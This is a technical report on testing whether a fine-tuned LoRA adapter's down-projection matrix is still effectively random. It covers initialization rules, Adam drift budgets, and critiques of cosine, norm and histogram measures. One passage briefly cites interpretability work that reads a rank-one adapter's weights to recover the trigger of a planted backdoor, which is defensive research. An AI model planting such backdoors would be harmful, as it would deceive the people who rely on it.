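# Measuring whether a trained LoRA down-projection matrix is still effectively random

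## The two LoRA matrices and four meanings of "still random"

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in 2021 by Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft, is a method for fine-tuning large neural networks. Ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight and has to store a gradient and optimiser state for each one. LoRA freezes the original weight matrices and trains two thin matrices beside each of them. On the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, according to the original abstract, which is reproduced on Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page.

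Take a single layer. It receives a vector x of d_in numbers and multiplies it by a weight matrix W_0 with d_out rows and d_in columns. With LoRA attached, the layer's output becomes

W_0 x + (α/r) B A x

The down-projection A has r rows and d_in columns, and compresses x to r numbers. The up-projection B has d_out rows and r columns, and turns those r numbers into a change to the output. The rank r is small, often 8 or 16, and α is a constant that the user picks before training. W_0 stays frozen. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W_0 holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 16 together hold 131,072. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) says that A extracts features from the input and B uses them to produce the desired output.

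*LoRA-FA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) write the product as AB, where A is a tall matrix, so the column space of their A is the row space of A in this report.

### How A starts

B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. A must then start at a nonzero value, so it is initialized randomly. The gradient of each matrix contains the other as a factor, so if both started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) calls this a saddle point.

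The distribution used to initialize A depends on the software. PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters of this kind, uses the "Kaiming-uniform" rule by default. The rule draws each entry uniformly between −b and b, and PyTorch's documentation gives the bound as b = gain × √(3/d_in). LoRA code, including PyTorch's own module, calls this function with a slope parameter of √5, which makes the gain 1/√3 and the bound 1/√d_in. The default slope of zero would make the bound √(6/d_in), nearly two and a half times as wide, so simulated fresh draws of A need the same slope parameter to match the actual initialization.

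PEFT's other common random initialization is Gaussian. Hugging Face describes it only as scaled by the rank. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance as 1/r², so the standard deviation is 1/r. The original LoRA paper also described a Gaussian A, but Microsoft's programmers used the uniform rule and left a comment that the difference should not affect performance (quoted by GitHub user awgu in a 2023 issue about the code).

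The choice of initialization may not affect performance, but it does affect measurements of drift. With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, A_0 has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 2.3 under the default initialization and about 16 under the Gaussian one. A drift of norm 0.5 is therefore a relative change of 22% from the default start and 3% from the Gaussian start.

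Some of PEFT's initialization options don't use a random A. PiSSA builds the adapter from the leading singular vectors of W_0, and EVA takes its starting directions from the layer's own activations. MiCA sets A to zero, freezes B and trains only A, so every number in A_T is learned. `init_lora_weights` is the setting to check before measuring anything.

### Which parts of A mean anything

Two adapters can have A matrices with no visible resemblance and still do exactly the same thing. For any invertible r × r matrix R,

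BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so someone can scramble the rows of A as they like, provided they unscramble the columns of B to match. At rank 1, R is a single number. Set it to −1 and both vectors flip sign. The relative change ρ of A is then 2, or 200%, and the adapter's behaviour has not changed at all. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, draw the practical conclusion that for r above 1 the r numbers in Ax are ill-posed objects to interpret. Their own variant of LoRA sets negative values of Ax to zero and keeps only the largest few, which leaves just reordering and positive rescaling as harmless changes.

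Because R is invertible, R⁻¹A and A have the same r-dimensional row space. If an input x is orthogonal to this subspace, then Ax = 0, so BAx = 0 for any B. *CARE-LoRA* (2026) points out that when A is frozen, the initial draw fixes the subspace and training B only adjusts coordinates inside it.

Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, compute a standard form that is the same for every factorisation of a given update. They factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A, where the Q matrices have orthonormal columns and the R matrices are r × r. They then take the singular value decomposition of R_B R_Aᵀ and multiply its left singular vectors by Q_B and its right singular vectors by Q_A. This gives r components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Signs remain arbitrary, and so do the directions when two strengths are equal. They also trained classifiers to predict,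 from an image adapter's weights, which facial attributes its training pictures had. A Transformer given the standard form reached a macro-F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over attributes) of 50.4, compared with 6.1 for one given the raw factors.

The standard form is of limited use for judging whether A is still random. It describes the product BA, which is zero at the start of training, so there is no initial form to compare with the trained one. The available comparison is between the row spaces of A_0 and A_T.

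### Four claims

It is easy to slide from one claim about A to another. Malekmohammadi and colleagues start from earlier reports that A barely moves during fine-tuning and, with the help of a derivation for a frozen A, arrive at the view that A works more like a random perturbation of the gradients than like a store of knowledge. The premise is about distance and the conclusion is about function. "A is still random" can mean at least four things:

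1. A_T is unmoved: it is numerically close to its own A_0.
2. A_T is typical: it looks like a fresh draw from the distribution that produced A_0.
3. A_T is unmatched: its row space fits the data or the task no better than the row space of a random matrix does.
4. A_T is replaceable: someone could put a random matrix in its place and lose nothing.

None of these guarantees any of the others. Some small examples make that concrete.

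The matrix A can be unmoved but not typical. With 4,096 inputs and rank 16, adding enough Gaussian noise to every entry of the default initialization for a relative change of 1% puts about 150 of the 65,536 entries outside the bound of ±1/64. A fresh draw has no entries outside that bound, so a strict test of the entries rejects the matrix even though it has barely changed. A can also be typical but not unmoved, as when it is replaced by a second draw with a new seed, which is nowhere near the first.

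The next example is an A that is unmoved but carries something learned. In a rank-1 adapter on the same layer, A's single row starts with a norm of about 0.58 and a weight of about 0.009 on any given input direction. Suppose one direction u carries the task's signal, with a standard deviation of 20 where every other direction has 1. Training adds 0.05 to the row's weight on u and changes nothing else, so the relative change in A is 9%. But the signal's share of the variance in Ax rises from 9% to 81%. Refitting B cannot produce that improvement from A_0, because at rank 1 B can only multiply the number Ax by constants. This A is therefore neither unmatched nor replaceable. If u is spread evenly over the coordinates, each entry shifts by less than 0.001, which is too little to see in a histogram of the entries. If u is a single coordinate, one entry stands out at nearly four times the initialization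 bound.

Zhu and colleagues give an example in which A is matched to the data but can still be replaced by a random matrix. Suppose the layer's inputs occupy only r directions, so that x = Fn, where F is a fixed matrix and n is a vector of r varying numbers. Suppose also that training aligns the row space of A_T with exactly those directions. If Q is a random matrix with r orthonormal rows and B′ = B_T A_T F(QF)⁻¹, then B′Qx equals B_T A_T x for every input the layer will ever see. The random matrix works because r random measurements are enough to recover r unknown numbers. Real activations aren't confined to r directions, so this example is an extreme case, and how close a given layer comes to it has to be measured.

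The opposite case, which most often causes confusion, is when A is frozen during training, so that A_T = A_0 exactly. This matrix is unmoved, typical and unmatched by construction. Suppose it is then replaced with a fresh draw, and B is refitted to reproduce the old outputs. If the inputs spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, the new rank-16 matrix preserves on average only r/d_in, or 0.4%, of the variance in the adapter's output. B had learned to use the sixteen numbers that the original A computed from each input, and these mostly can't be recovered from the new matrix's outputs. Yet someone who had started training with the fresh draw could have expected an equally good adapter, since neither draw is special.

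So "replaceable" is ambiguous unless we specify when A is swapped and what happens to B. Swapping A before training tests whether the task needs a learned A. Swapping it in a finished adapter and then refitting B tests whether the new matrix captures the same information from the inputs. Swapping it without changing B breaks most adapters, even those whose A never learned anything, so it gives almost no evidence about whether A is still random.

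### Why it matters who chose the directions

Whether A is still random matters most to people who try to interpret adapters. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a rank-1 adapter for Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, trained on 1,000 worked reasoning problems, and interprets the single number Ax at each adapted matrix. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses A, the "read vector" of a rank-one adapter with a planted backdoor, to try to recover the backdoor's trigger. Masiak and colleagues treat each row of A as the condition under which a component of the adapter fires.

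All of this assumes that training changed A. Even a row that stayed at its random initialization would have some inputs that activate it most strongly. An analyst could find a theme in those inputs, and the resulting description might even be accurate about when the row activates. But a different seed with the same training data would have given a different list of inputs. This is a real concern because Zhu and colleagues found that the similarity of trained A matrices depends on the seed and not the task. A sensible precaution is to run the same reading on random directions. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, readings of random directions never identified the target.

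At higher ranks, training B reduces the problem only a little, by selecting directions within A's row space. If that space is a random 16-dimensional subspace of 4,096 dimensions, even the best direction in it typically has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the direction that would best suit the task.

### Noise drift and functional change

The difference A_T − A_0 is the drift, whatever caused it. It counts as noise drift if it leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged, or if B could fully compensate for it. It counts as functional change if the adapter would behave measurably differently without it, even after a refit of B. The test is to restore A_0, solve for the B that best reproduces the trained adapter's output, and measure what the refitted adapter fails to reproduce. The test uses A_0 rather than a fresh random draw because a fresh draw would also discard everything B learned about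 the original sixteen numbers.

Drift in A can be harmless in two ways. Training may only recombine the rows, so that A_T = RA_0. Then B_T A_T = (B_T R)A_0, so A_0 with B_T R in place of B_T gives the same update. Or A may move along input directions that the layer hardly ever receives. Drift that makes no difference to the output counts as noise, even if a steady gradient pushes A in that direction for the whole run.

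If a theorem by Zhang and colleagues held exactly, all drift would be noise drift. In the notation used here, the theorem is that B_T A_T ≈ B′A_0 for some B′, assuming A_0 and A_T both have full rank. But full rank does not guarantee a close approximation, because every row of B′A_0 lies in the row space of A_0 whatever B′ is, and the row spaces of two full-rank matrices may overlap very little. We need to find out how good the approximation is for a real adapter on the inputs it receives.

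The tests address different claims. The Frobenius norm of the drift and the cosine between A_0 and A_T show whether A is unmoved, and the distribution of its entries shows whether it is typical. Principal angles between the row spaces of A_0 and A_T ignore any recombination of rows, but they weight a direction the model never uses the same as one it uses constantly. Alignment with activations and gradients addresses whether A is matched to the data or the task. Training with frozen or resampled matrices shows whether the task needs a learned A. Replacing A_T with A_0 in a finished adapter and refitting B comes closest to measuring functional change.

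## How training moves A, and how far noise alone would carry it

Write W for the layer's effective weight matrix, W_0 + sBA, where s = α/r. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W, a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns. Ordinary fine-tuning would subtract a multiple of G from the weights. LoRA can change W only through B and A, so the chain rule has to turn G into a gradient for each factor. A small change dB changes W by s·dB·A, and a small change dA changes W by s·B·dA. Matching these against G gives the formulas that Malekmohammadi and colleagues use:

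∇_B = s G Aᵀ

∇_A = s Bᵀ G

For a single input x, G equals δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Row i of ∇_A is then x multiplied by the scalar s(Bᵀδ)_i. The input determines the line along which each row of A moves, and B and δ determine the sign and size of the movement.

At the start B is zero, so ∇_A is zero and A doesn't move at the first step. B does. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the first two steps give

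B_1 = −ηs G_0 A_0ᵀ

A_2 = A_0 + η²s² A_0 G_0ᵀ G_1

B is now of order η. Since B is a factor in A's gradient, A's drift is of order η².

While the gradients keep pointing the same way, B grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the updates to A grow with it, so A's drift after T steps is proportional to (ηT)². The drift is therefore of order η² only for a fixed number of steps. Training ten times longer at the same learning rate can multiply it by a hundred.

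### The "almost frozen" lemma

Malekmohammadi and colleagues build on this argument in an appendix headed "Component A is almost frozen when fine-tuning with LoRA". Their lemma assumes that B starts at zero, that s = 1, and that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, plain gradient descent on random batches) updates both matrices for T steps. Then

W_T = W_0 − η (Σ G_t) A_0ᵀA_0 + O(η³)

The middle term has the form that training with A frozen would produce. A's movement contributes only through the last term, which is smaller by a factor of η².

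The proof rests on a theorem from Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *Flora*, the earlier work that described LoRA's training as approximately a random projection of the gradient. The theorem needs one more assumption: at every point in training, the sum of all gradients so far has a Frobenius norm of at most L. In that case A_t = A_0 + ηA_0 f(t) for a d_in × d_in matrix f(t), and a bound on the size of f(t) implies

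ρ ≤ η²L² / (1 − η²L²)

The product ηL is roughly how far the same gradients would have moved W in ordinary fine-tuning. If ηL is 0.1, the relative change of A is at most about 1%.

This bound is too low when the gradients are noisy. Suppose W, A and B are single numbers, A_0 is 1, and the gradient alternates between +1 and −1. The running sum never exceeds 1, so L = 1 and the bound is about η². But B is nonzero only on the steps where the gradient is −1, and each of those steps lowers A by about η², so after 1,000 steps A has drifted by about 500η². For a fixed T the drift is still of order η², as in the lemma, but the hidden constant can grow with the length of training even when the gradients sum to almost zero.

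Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, derive the same orders, B_t = O(η) and A_t = A_0 + O(η²), for a fixed number of steps and a small enough η. They study reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Like Malekmohammadi and colleagues, they prove their result for gradient descent but run their language-model experiments with AdamW, for which the argument fails.

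### Why Adam breaks the argument

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, keeps two running averages for every entry of a matrix: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. After a correction for the averages' zero start, each step changes the entry by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If every gradient were a thousand times smaller, m and √v would both be a thousand times smaller and the step would be the same. The small factor B, which kept A nearly still under SGD, cancels.

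At the first step, an entry of A has zero gradient and does not move. At the second step, its gradient is some tiny number g. With Adam's usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, the bias-corrected m is 0.53g and the bias-corrected √v is 0.71|g|, so the entry moves by 0.74η. After two steps it has moved a distance of order η, whereas SGD would have moved it a distance of order η².

Entries whose gradients are comparable to ε are an exception. A typical gradient of 10⁻⁸ roughly halves the step, and much smaller gradients nearly stop it. *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (Liao and Yu, 2026) discusses this case and proves that an Adam step can't exceed a fixed multiple of η, whatever the gradients. With the usual constants, that multiple is about 73, which is very loose. A gradient that appears suddenly after a long run of near-zero gradients gives a step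 of about 3η.

Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analyse SignSGD, an Adam-like optimizer that moves each entry by exactly η against the sign of its gradient. They let the layer width n and the rank r grow, and split each step's change in the adapter's output into parts from the change in A, the change in B, and the two changes together. At the learning rate that keeps training stable, A's part shrinks like 1/√r while B's part keeps its size. They conclude that the adapter increasingly behaves like a random projection with A fixed at its starting values. Malekmohammadi and colleagues cite them to support the claim that A is nearly frozen.

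But that split covers one step at a time. B's part is the new change in B multiplied by the current Ax, which includes all of A's earlier drift. Under the same paper's scaling, with the standard 1/r multiplier, Ax grows to order √n while A_0x stays of order 1, so on a wide layer nearly all of Ax would come from the drift. The analysis doesn't show that A stayed fixed, and its scaling makes it doubtful that A still acts as a random projection.

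That scaling comes from training on a single input, where each step pushes Ax in a consistent direction. On a layer with 4,096 inputs of typical size 1 and η = 0.0002, one aligned step changes a row of A by only about 2% of its norm, but changes Ax by about 0.65, more than its starting size of about 0.58. In real batches, gradients from different inputs partly cancel. Liao and Yu measured the alignment between A's updates and the layer's inputs in four sizes of Qwen2.5. The single-input theory predicts that this alignment grows in proportion to width. Near the start of training, they found that it grew as width to the power 0.3 in the attention query layers and 1.6 in a feed-forward layer.

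### A drift budget for Adam

If Adam moves every entry by roughly η per update regardless of gradient size, the learning rate, the number of updates and the initial scale largely determine how far A can go. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a fine-tuning study by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the timescale on which A leaves its starting state as A's initial standard deviation divided by its learning rate.

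With d_in = 4,096, the default initialization gives A's entries a standard deviation of 1/(64√3), or 0.0090. At η = 0.0002, moving an entry by one standard deviation takes about 45 steps in the same direction.

Now suppose the gradients are pure noise, with signs that are random and independent from step to step. The entry then makes a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 1,000 steps that distance is

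0.0002 × √1000 = 0.0063

Every entry behaves the same way on average, so the whole matrix A changes by 0.0063/0.0090, or 70%, of its norm, even though no learning has occurred.

Adam's averaging hardly affects this figure. With noisy gradients, m averages about ten recent gradients that mostly cancel, so a single step is only about 0.23η long. But successive steps share most of their gradients and tend to point the same way, so the total distance is still about η√T.

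For any learning-rate schedule, the random-walk figure ρ is the square root of the sum of the squared learning rates, divided by the initial standard deviation. If η falls linearly to zero instead of staying constant, the sum of squares is a third as large and ρ drops to about 0.40. The corresponding ceiling assumes that all steps have the same sign, so it uses the sum of the learning rates. For 1,000 steps at a constant rate of 0.0002, that sum is 0.2, which is 22 times the initial standard deviation. This ceiling is approximate because single Adam steps can exceed η.

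| Initialization (d_in = 4,096) | Learning rate | Updates | ρ from a random walk | ρ if all steps agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.0002, constant | 100 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| Default | 0.0002, constant | 1,000 | 0.70 | 22 |
| Default | 0.0002, linear decay | 1,000 | 0.40 | 11 |
| Default | 0.0002, constant | 10,000 | 2.2 | 222 |
| Default | 0.00001, constant | 1,000 | 0.035 | 1.1 |
| Gaussian, r = 16 | 0.0002, constant | 1,000 | 0.10 | 3.2 |

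The last row has the same absolute drift as the second. Its ρ is seven times smaller only because the Gaussian entries start out seven times larger.

The gap between the two right-hand columns is wide because a steady gradient component moves an entry in proportion to T, while noise moves it in proportion to √T. Over 1,000 updates, a steady component worth only 3% of an entry's typical gradient moves the entry as far as the noise does. A fairly weak signal can therefore account for most of the drift in a long training run.

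Drift in real runs can be larger or smaller than the random-walk estimate. It can be larger because A's gradients grow as B grows, and v lags behind them because it averages over roughly the last thousand steps. If the gradient variance rises in proportion to the step number, this lag adds about a third to the drift over the first 1,000 steps. The drift will stay below the estimate if the loss pulls A back whenever it drifts.

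In this budget, "noise" means noise in the gradients, which is one cause of A's movement. "Noise drift" describes movement by its effect. The two terms aren't interchangeable, because a random walk caused by gradient noise can change what the adapter does.

### Learning rates, weight decay and rounding

A's random-walk drift depends on A's learning rate, not B's. LoRA+, which gives B a higher learning rate than A, can therefore leave A looking frozen while B learns quickly. In their Llama 3-8B experiments, Liao and Yu hold A's learning rate at 0.00001 and raise B's to as much as 4,000 times that, so A's random-walk drift is the same at every ratio.

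When both matrices share a learning rate, Adam can move their entries equally far. The movement is easier to see in B, which starts at zero, than in A, where it is added to random initial values. Thinking Machines used one learning rate for both matrices and found that, at the end of full training runs, B had a larger spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) than A. They also point out that changes in A hardly affect the output while B is small. Adam still takes full-sized steps in A during that period, so some of the drift accumulates before it can help or harm the model much.

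A low learning rate alone can explain an unmoved A. The reinforcement-learning runs of Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for 500 steps on a model whose main layers have 1,536 inputs. In their standard LoRA baseline, A starts with a standard deviation of 0.026. With one optimizer update per step, ρ would be 0.9% if the updates followed a random walk and about 20% if each entry's updates all had the same sign. But each batch held 128 prompts and each mini-batch 32, so if a "step" means a whole batch, Adam updated A 2,000 times and the figures rise to 1.8% and 78%.

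They also tested an adapter whose A starts at the leading singular vectors of W_0, and report that A stayed highly similar to those vectors throughout training. A random walk of 1% or 2% would leave that similarity above 0.999. The result is therefore expected from the step size alone and gives little evidence that training preferred those directions.

Weight decay moves A even without a gradient. AdamW multiplies each entry by 1 − ηω at every step, where ω is the decay setting, so A shrinks slightly even at the first step. At η = 0.0002 and ω = 0.1, A_0 loses 2% of its size in 1,000 steps and 18% in 10,000. This shrinkage raises ρ but doesn't change the row space, and B can offset it by growing, so it counts as noise drift. Older versions of Adam add the decay term to the gradient instead. A's first gradient is then ωA_0, which Adam rescales so that every entry moves by about η towards zero.

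Rounding can keep A from changing during training. Near 0.009, the 16-bit format bfloat16 can only represent numbers in steps of about 0.00006. If a program stores A in that format and adds updates of 0.00001, ordinary rounding returns entries of that size to their old values. B trains normally because it starts at zero, where the numbers the format can represent are much closer together. The number format is therefore the first thing to check when B has trained but A hasn't moved at all.

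### Initialization noise and learned signal

Size alone doesn't show how much the drift contributes to the output. Liao and Yu separate the two contributions exactly. Leaving weight decay aside, the adapter's output on an input x is

sB_T A_T x = sB_T A_0 x + sB_T (A_T − A_0) x

The first term is called initialization noise and the second the learned signal. Each is measured by its mean squared size per output coordinate. The two sizes don't necessarily add up to the size of the whole output, because the terms can reinforce or cancel each other.

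In fine-tuning runs on Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3-8B, the first term dominated under a standard initialization with variance 1/n, where n is the layer's width. Most of the output therefore passed through A's initial random values. Reducing the variance to 1/n² made the second term dominate in both models.

Calling the first term "initialization noise" can be misleading, because it contains B_T, which is fully trained. In frozen-A training, the second term is zero and the whole output counts as noise, yet the adapter can still learn its task. A large first term shows that B relies on the random features in A_0x, not that those features are useless.

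Changing the initialization is a good test of what ρ can reveal. In one comparison on Llama 3-8B, Liao and Yu used a learning rate of 0.00001 for A, with initial standard deviations of 1/128 and 1/8,192 on layers of width 4,096. Over 1,000 updates, a random walk would give a ρ of 4% in the first case and 260% in the second. The best arithmetic accuracies across the values they tried for the multiplier α/r were 76.4% and 77.5%, respectively. A would look almost untouched in the first adapter and almost entirely rewritten in the second if judged by ρ, although the two adapters are about equally good at arithmetic.

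### Comparing a measured ρ with the budget

A measured ρ means little without the ρ that noise alone would produce in the same run. Suppose the measured ρ is 0.1 after 1,000 updates, with the default initialization and 4,096 inputs. At a constant learning rate of 0.0002, noise alone would give 0.70, so A has moved much less than it would in a random walk. Either its steps cancelled or something such as ε or rounding limited its movement. At a constant learning rate of 0.00001, noise alone would give 0.035, so a ρ of 0.1 suggests that the gradients persisted in one direction.

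The estimate needs only the logged learning rates and the actual A_0. Saved checkpoints provide a rough check, because at a constant learning rate the drift doubles between update 250 and update 1,000 if A follows a random walk, and quadruples if it moves steadily in one direction. A control run on scrambled labels can measure the noise directly, so that the estimate doesn't rely on the formula's assumptions about it.

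## The size of the change: Frobenius norm, cosine and entry distribution

The simplest test asks how far A has moved. The relative change is

ρ = ‖A_T − A_0‖_F / ‖A_0‖_F

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. A ρ of 0 means that no entry moved. Replacing A with a second draw from the same distribution gives a ρ of about 1.41, because the squared norms of two unrelated matrices add.

Many papers report a cosine instead. They write out the entries of each matrix as one long vector ("flattening") and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the drift is at right angles to A_0, Pythagoras' theorem gives

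cos(A_0, A_T) = 1/√(1 + ρ²)

The drift is normally almost at right angles to A_0. A rank-16 A with 4,096 inputs has 65,536 entries, and a random drift in that many dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.004 with A_0. A ρ of 0.3 therefore gives a cosine of 0.96 between A and A_0. For small changes this cosine is about 1 − ρ²/2, which makes a small drift look much smaller. Readers will probably conclude from a cosine of 0.96 that A barely changed, but probably not from a drift of 30%, although both numbers describe the same matrix.

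The cosine also doesn't change when A is rescaled. If weight decay shrinks every entry of A by 18% and nothing else changes, ρ is 0.18 and the cosine is exactly 1.

Comparing ‖A_T‖ with ‖A_0‖ is the weakest of the common measures. Drift of relative size ρ at right angles to A_0 multiplies the norm by √(1 + ρ²), so a 30% drift increases the norm by only 4.4%. A second random draw has almost the same norm as the first, so the matrix could be completely different even if the norm is unchanged. The norm is useful when combined with the cosine. If g is the ratio ‖A_T‖/‖A_0‖, then ρ² = 1 + g² − 2g·cos(A_0, A_T), whatever the direction of the drift.

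| ρ | Cosine with A_0 | ‖A_T‖/‖A_0‖ | Cosine between two adapters with the same A_0 and unrelated drifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 | 0.990 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 | 1.044 | 0.917 |
| 0.7 | 0.819 | 1.221 | 0.671 |
| 1.0 | 0.707 | 1.414 | 0.500 |
| 2.0 | 0.447 | 2.236 | 0.200 |

All the rows assume drift at right angles to A_0.

### Norm curves

*Stable-LoRA* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) plots the norms of A and B during fine-tuning of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 on HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about how a passage continues. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to the query and value projections. The paper shows the curves without listing values. B's norm grows quickly from near zero, while A's stays steady at a higher level and never falls below its starting value. Wu and colleagues infer that the initialization continues to have an influence throughout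 training.

The norm curve doesn't establish this, though it may be true. Random drift lengthens A, so the norm would stay above its starting value even if the drift had become much larger than A_0. A steady curve doesn't rule out a sizeable drift either. Their runs lasted 1,000 steps, with learning rates between 0.00005 and 0.0008 that warmed up and then fell linearly. In a layer with 896 inputs, a random walk at a peak rate of 0.0002 would give a ρ of about 0.19 under the default initialization but raise the norm by only 1.8%, which few readers would notice on a plot.

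(The paper gives the starting range of A's entries as ±1/n, where n is the layer's width. This is probably a slip for ±1/√n. With entries that small, a random walk at even the lowest learning rate would lengthen A by about 70%.)

### Cosines across 27 tasks

The best-known picture of an unmoved A comes from Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025), in *IPA*. They trained adapters for Google's Flan-T5 language model on each of the 27 difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Each run used only a few training examples and a fixed number of steps, enough to bring the training loss to zero. All the runs shared one random seed, so they started from the same A_0.

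For each task, Yin and colleagues flattened the trained A matrices from all the adapted layers into one vector and took its cosine with the shared starting vector. They also compared the tasks in pairs, separately for A, B and the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning. They report the results as heat maps without printed numbers. A stays close to its starting value and looks about equally similar across all pairs of tasks. B and ordinary fine-tuning both show blocks of related tasks, and the blocks nearly coincide. Yin and colleagues conclude that A is mainly a random feature projector and that B absorbs almost all of the task-specific information.

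The comparison with the start is fair evidence that A didn't move much, but the paper doesn't give the rank or the number of steps for this experiment, so nobody can compare the drift with what noise would produce. The comparison between tasks is much weaker evidence, because Yin and colleagues took cosines of A_T without subtracting A_0. For ordinary fine-tuning, they subtracted the starting weights first, and B_T is already a difference because B starts at zero.

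This matters a great deal. Suppose two adapters start from the same A_0, each drifts by ρ at right angles to it, and the two drifts have a cosine of k with each other. Then the cosine between the trained matrices is

(1 + kρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

With ρ = 0.3, unrelated drifts give a cosine of 0.917 and identical drifts give 1. With ρ = 0.1, the range is 0.990 to 1. The heat map of A_T would therefore look almost uniform even if the drifts in A contained the same blocks of related tasks as B. Computing the cosines between the drifts themselves, A_T − A_0, for each pair of tasks would fix this. A uniform map would then be evidence that A's movement doesn't depend on the task.

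Joining the layers into one vector can also hide a change confined to a few layers. If all the layers have equal norms, and 5% of them have a ρ of 1 while the rest do not change, the joined vector has a ρ of 0.22 and a cosine of 0.98 with its initial value. Reporting the layers separately avoids this and takes no extra work.

### Column magnitudes and directions

Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, split the change into two parts. They borrowed the split from DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the magnitude and direction of weights separately. Column j of A holds the r weights that A's rows give to input coordinate j. The column's norm m_j is its magnitude, and the column divided by m_j is its direction. Two averages over the columns summarize the change:

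ΔM = average of |m_j before − m_j after|

ΔD = average of 1 − cos(column j before, column j after)

Ban and Ji fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on summarization examples from Dolly-15K, a set of human-written instructions, and Qwen2-7B on 3,000 English examples from the multilingual collection xP3. Both runs used rank-8 adapters on the query projections, a learning rate of 0.0003 and three epochs. Because B starts at zero, its columns have no initial direction to compare against, so they compared the checkpoint from the second step with the last one. Again, the paper plots the values for each layer but doesn't list them. A changes mainly in magnitude and very little in direction, while B accounts for most of the change in direction. They read this as a sign that A is closer to a fixed feature projector and that B encodes the knowledge.

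Noise could produce much of this contrast. ΔM has the same units as the weights and grows in proportion to the drift. ΔD is dimensionless and grows with the square of the drift, so it stays tiny for any matrix that starts with large random entries and moves a little. B starts at zero and is only one or two small updates away from it at the second step, so almost any later update will change the direction of its columns.

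In the Qwen2-7B run, three epochs came to about 140 updates if each update combined two batches of 32. If A and B had both taken random steps of the usual Adam size at a constant learning rate, ΔD would have been about 0.06 for A and above 0.6 for B, even though the two matrices had moved equally far and neither had learned anything.

Ban and Ji raise another difficulty with using cosines to compare A matrices, which is that B can compensate for any invertible mixing of A's rows. For that reason they also compared subspaces, which the next section covers. The column measures have the same weakness. If training rotates the r numbers in Ax and B rotates them back, every column of A changes direction but keeps its magnitude. Doubling A and halving B changes every column's magnitude and leaves the directions alone. Both changes are noise drift, but each shows up as a change in one of the two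 averages.

The individual magnitudes may be more useful than their average. If a single m_j grows to four times its starting value, A has begun to weight one input coordinate heavily, which is worth investigating. But averaged over Qwen2-7B's 3,584 columns, that growth would add less than 0.1% of a typical magnitude to ΔM.

### Histograms of the entries

A histogram of its entries tests whether A_T is typical of a fresh random draw. In their paper on LoRA-FA, a method that freezes A, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters on LLaMA3-8B and plotted the entries of A before and after training for seven kinds of layer. Matrices that started Gaussian stayed Gaussian, while those that started uniform drifted towards a bell shape. The drift was strongest in the adapter for the feed-forward block's down-projection (a frozen layer of the model itself, not LoRA's A), where A ended up looking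 strongly Gaussian.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a tendency of A to evolve towards a Gaussian distribution. There is a duller explanation. The sum of many small, weakly related steps is roughly Gaussian, and adding a Gaussian drift to uniform entries rounds off the corners of their histogram. The standard measure of this is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. Under independent Gaussian drift it becomes

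−1.2 / (1 + ρ²)²

This would also explain why one kind of layer stands out, even if it learned no more than the others. LLaMA3-8B's feed-forward down-projection has 14,336 inputs, while most other layers have 4,096. The default initialization gives layers with more inputs smaller entries, so the same absolute drift produces a ρ 1.9 times as large. If the other layers had a ρ of 0.4, their excess kurtosis would be −0.89, and the down-projection's would be −0.49.

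A bell-shaped distribution of entries does not show that A is still random, because training can produce one too. In *TLoRA*, Islam (2025) puts a small trainable matrix between two frozen random ones. The trainable matrix starts at zero, so its final entries come entirely from training. After fine-tuning RoBERTa-large at rank 32, Islam found that these entries had a Gaussian-like distribution.

A histogram of A's entries is a limited test of randomness because it discards their positions. Sorting the entries of A_0 by size and refilling the matrix in that order would produce an obviously non-random matrix with the same histogram. A histogram that differs from the initialization therefore shows that A moved, but a match is very little evidence that A is still random.

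### When A_0 is missing

Released adapters normally contain A_T, B_T and the settings, but not A_0. The best way to recover A_0 is to run the original training code up to the first step. This requires the same seed and usually the same library versions and list of adapted layers. Any extra random number drawn beforehand shifts the sequence, so even reordering the setup code can produce a different A_0.

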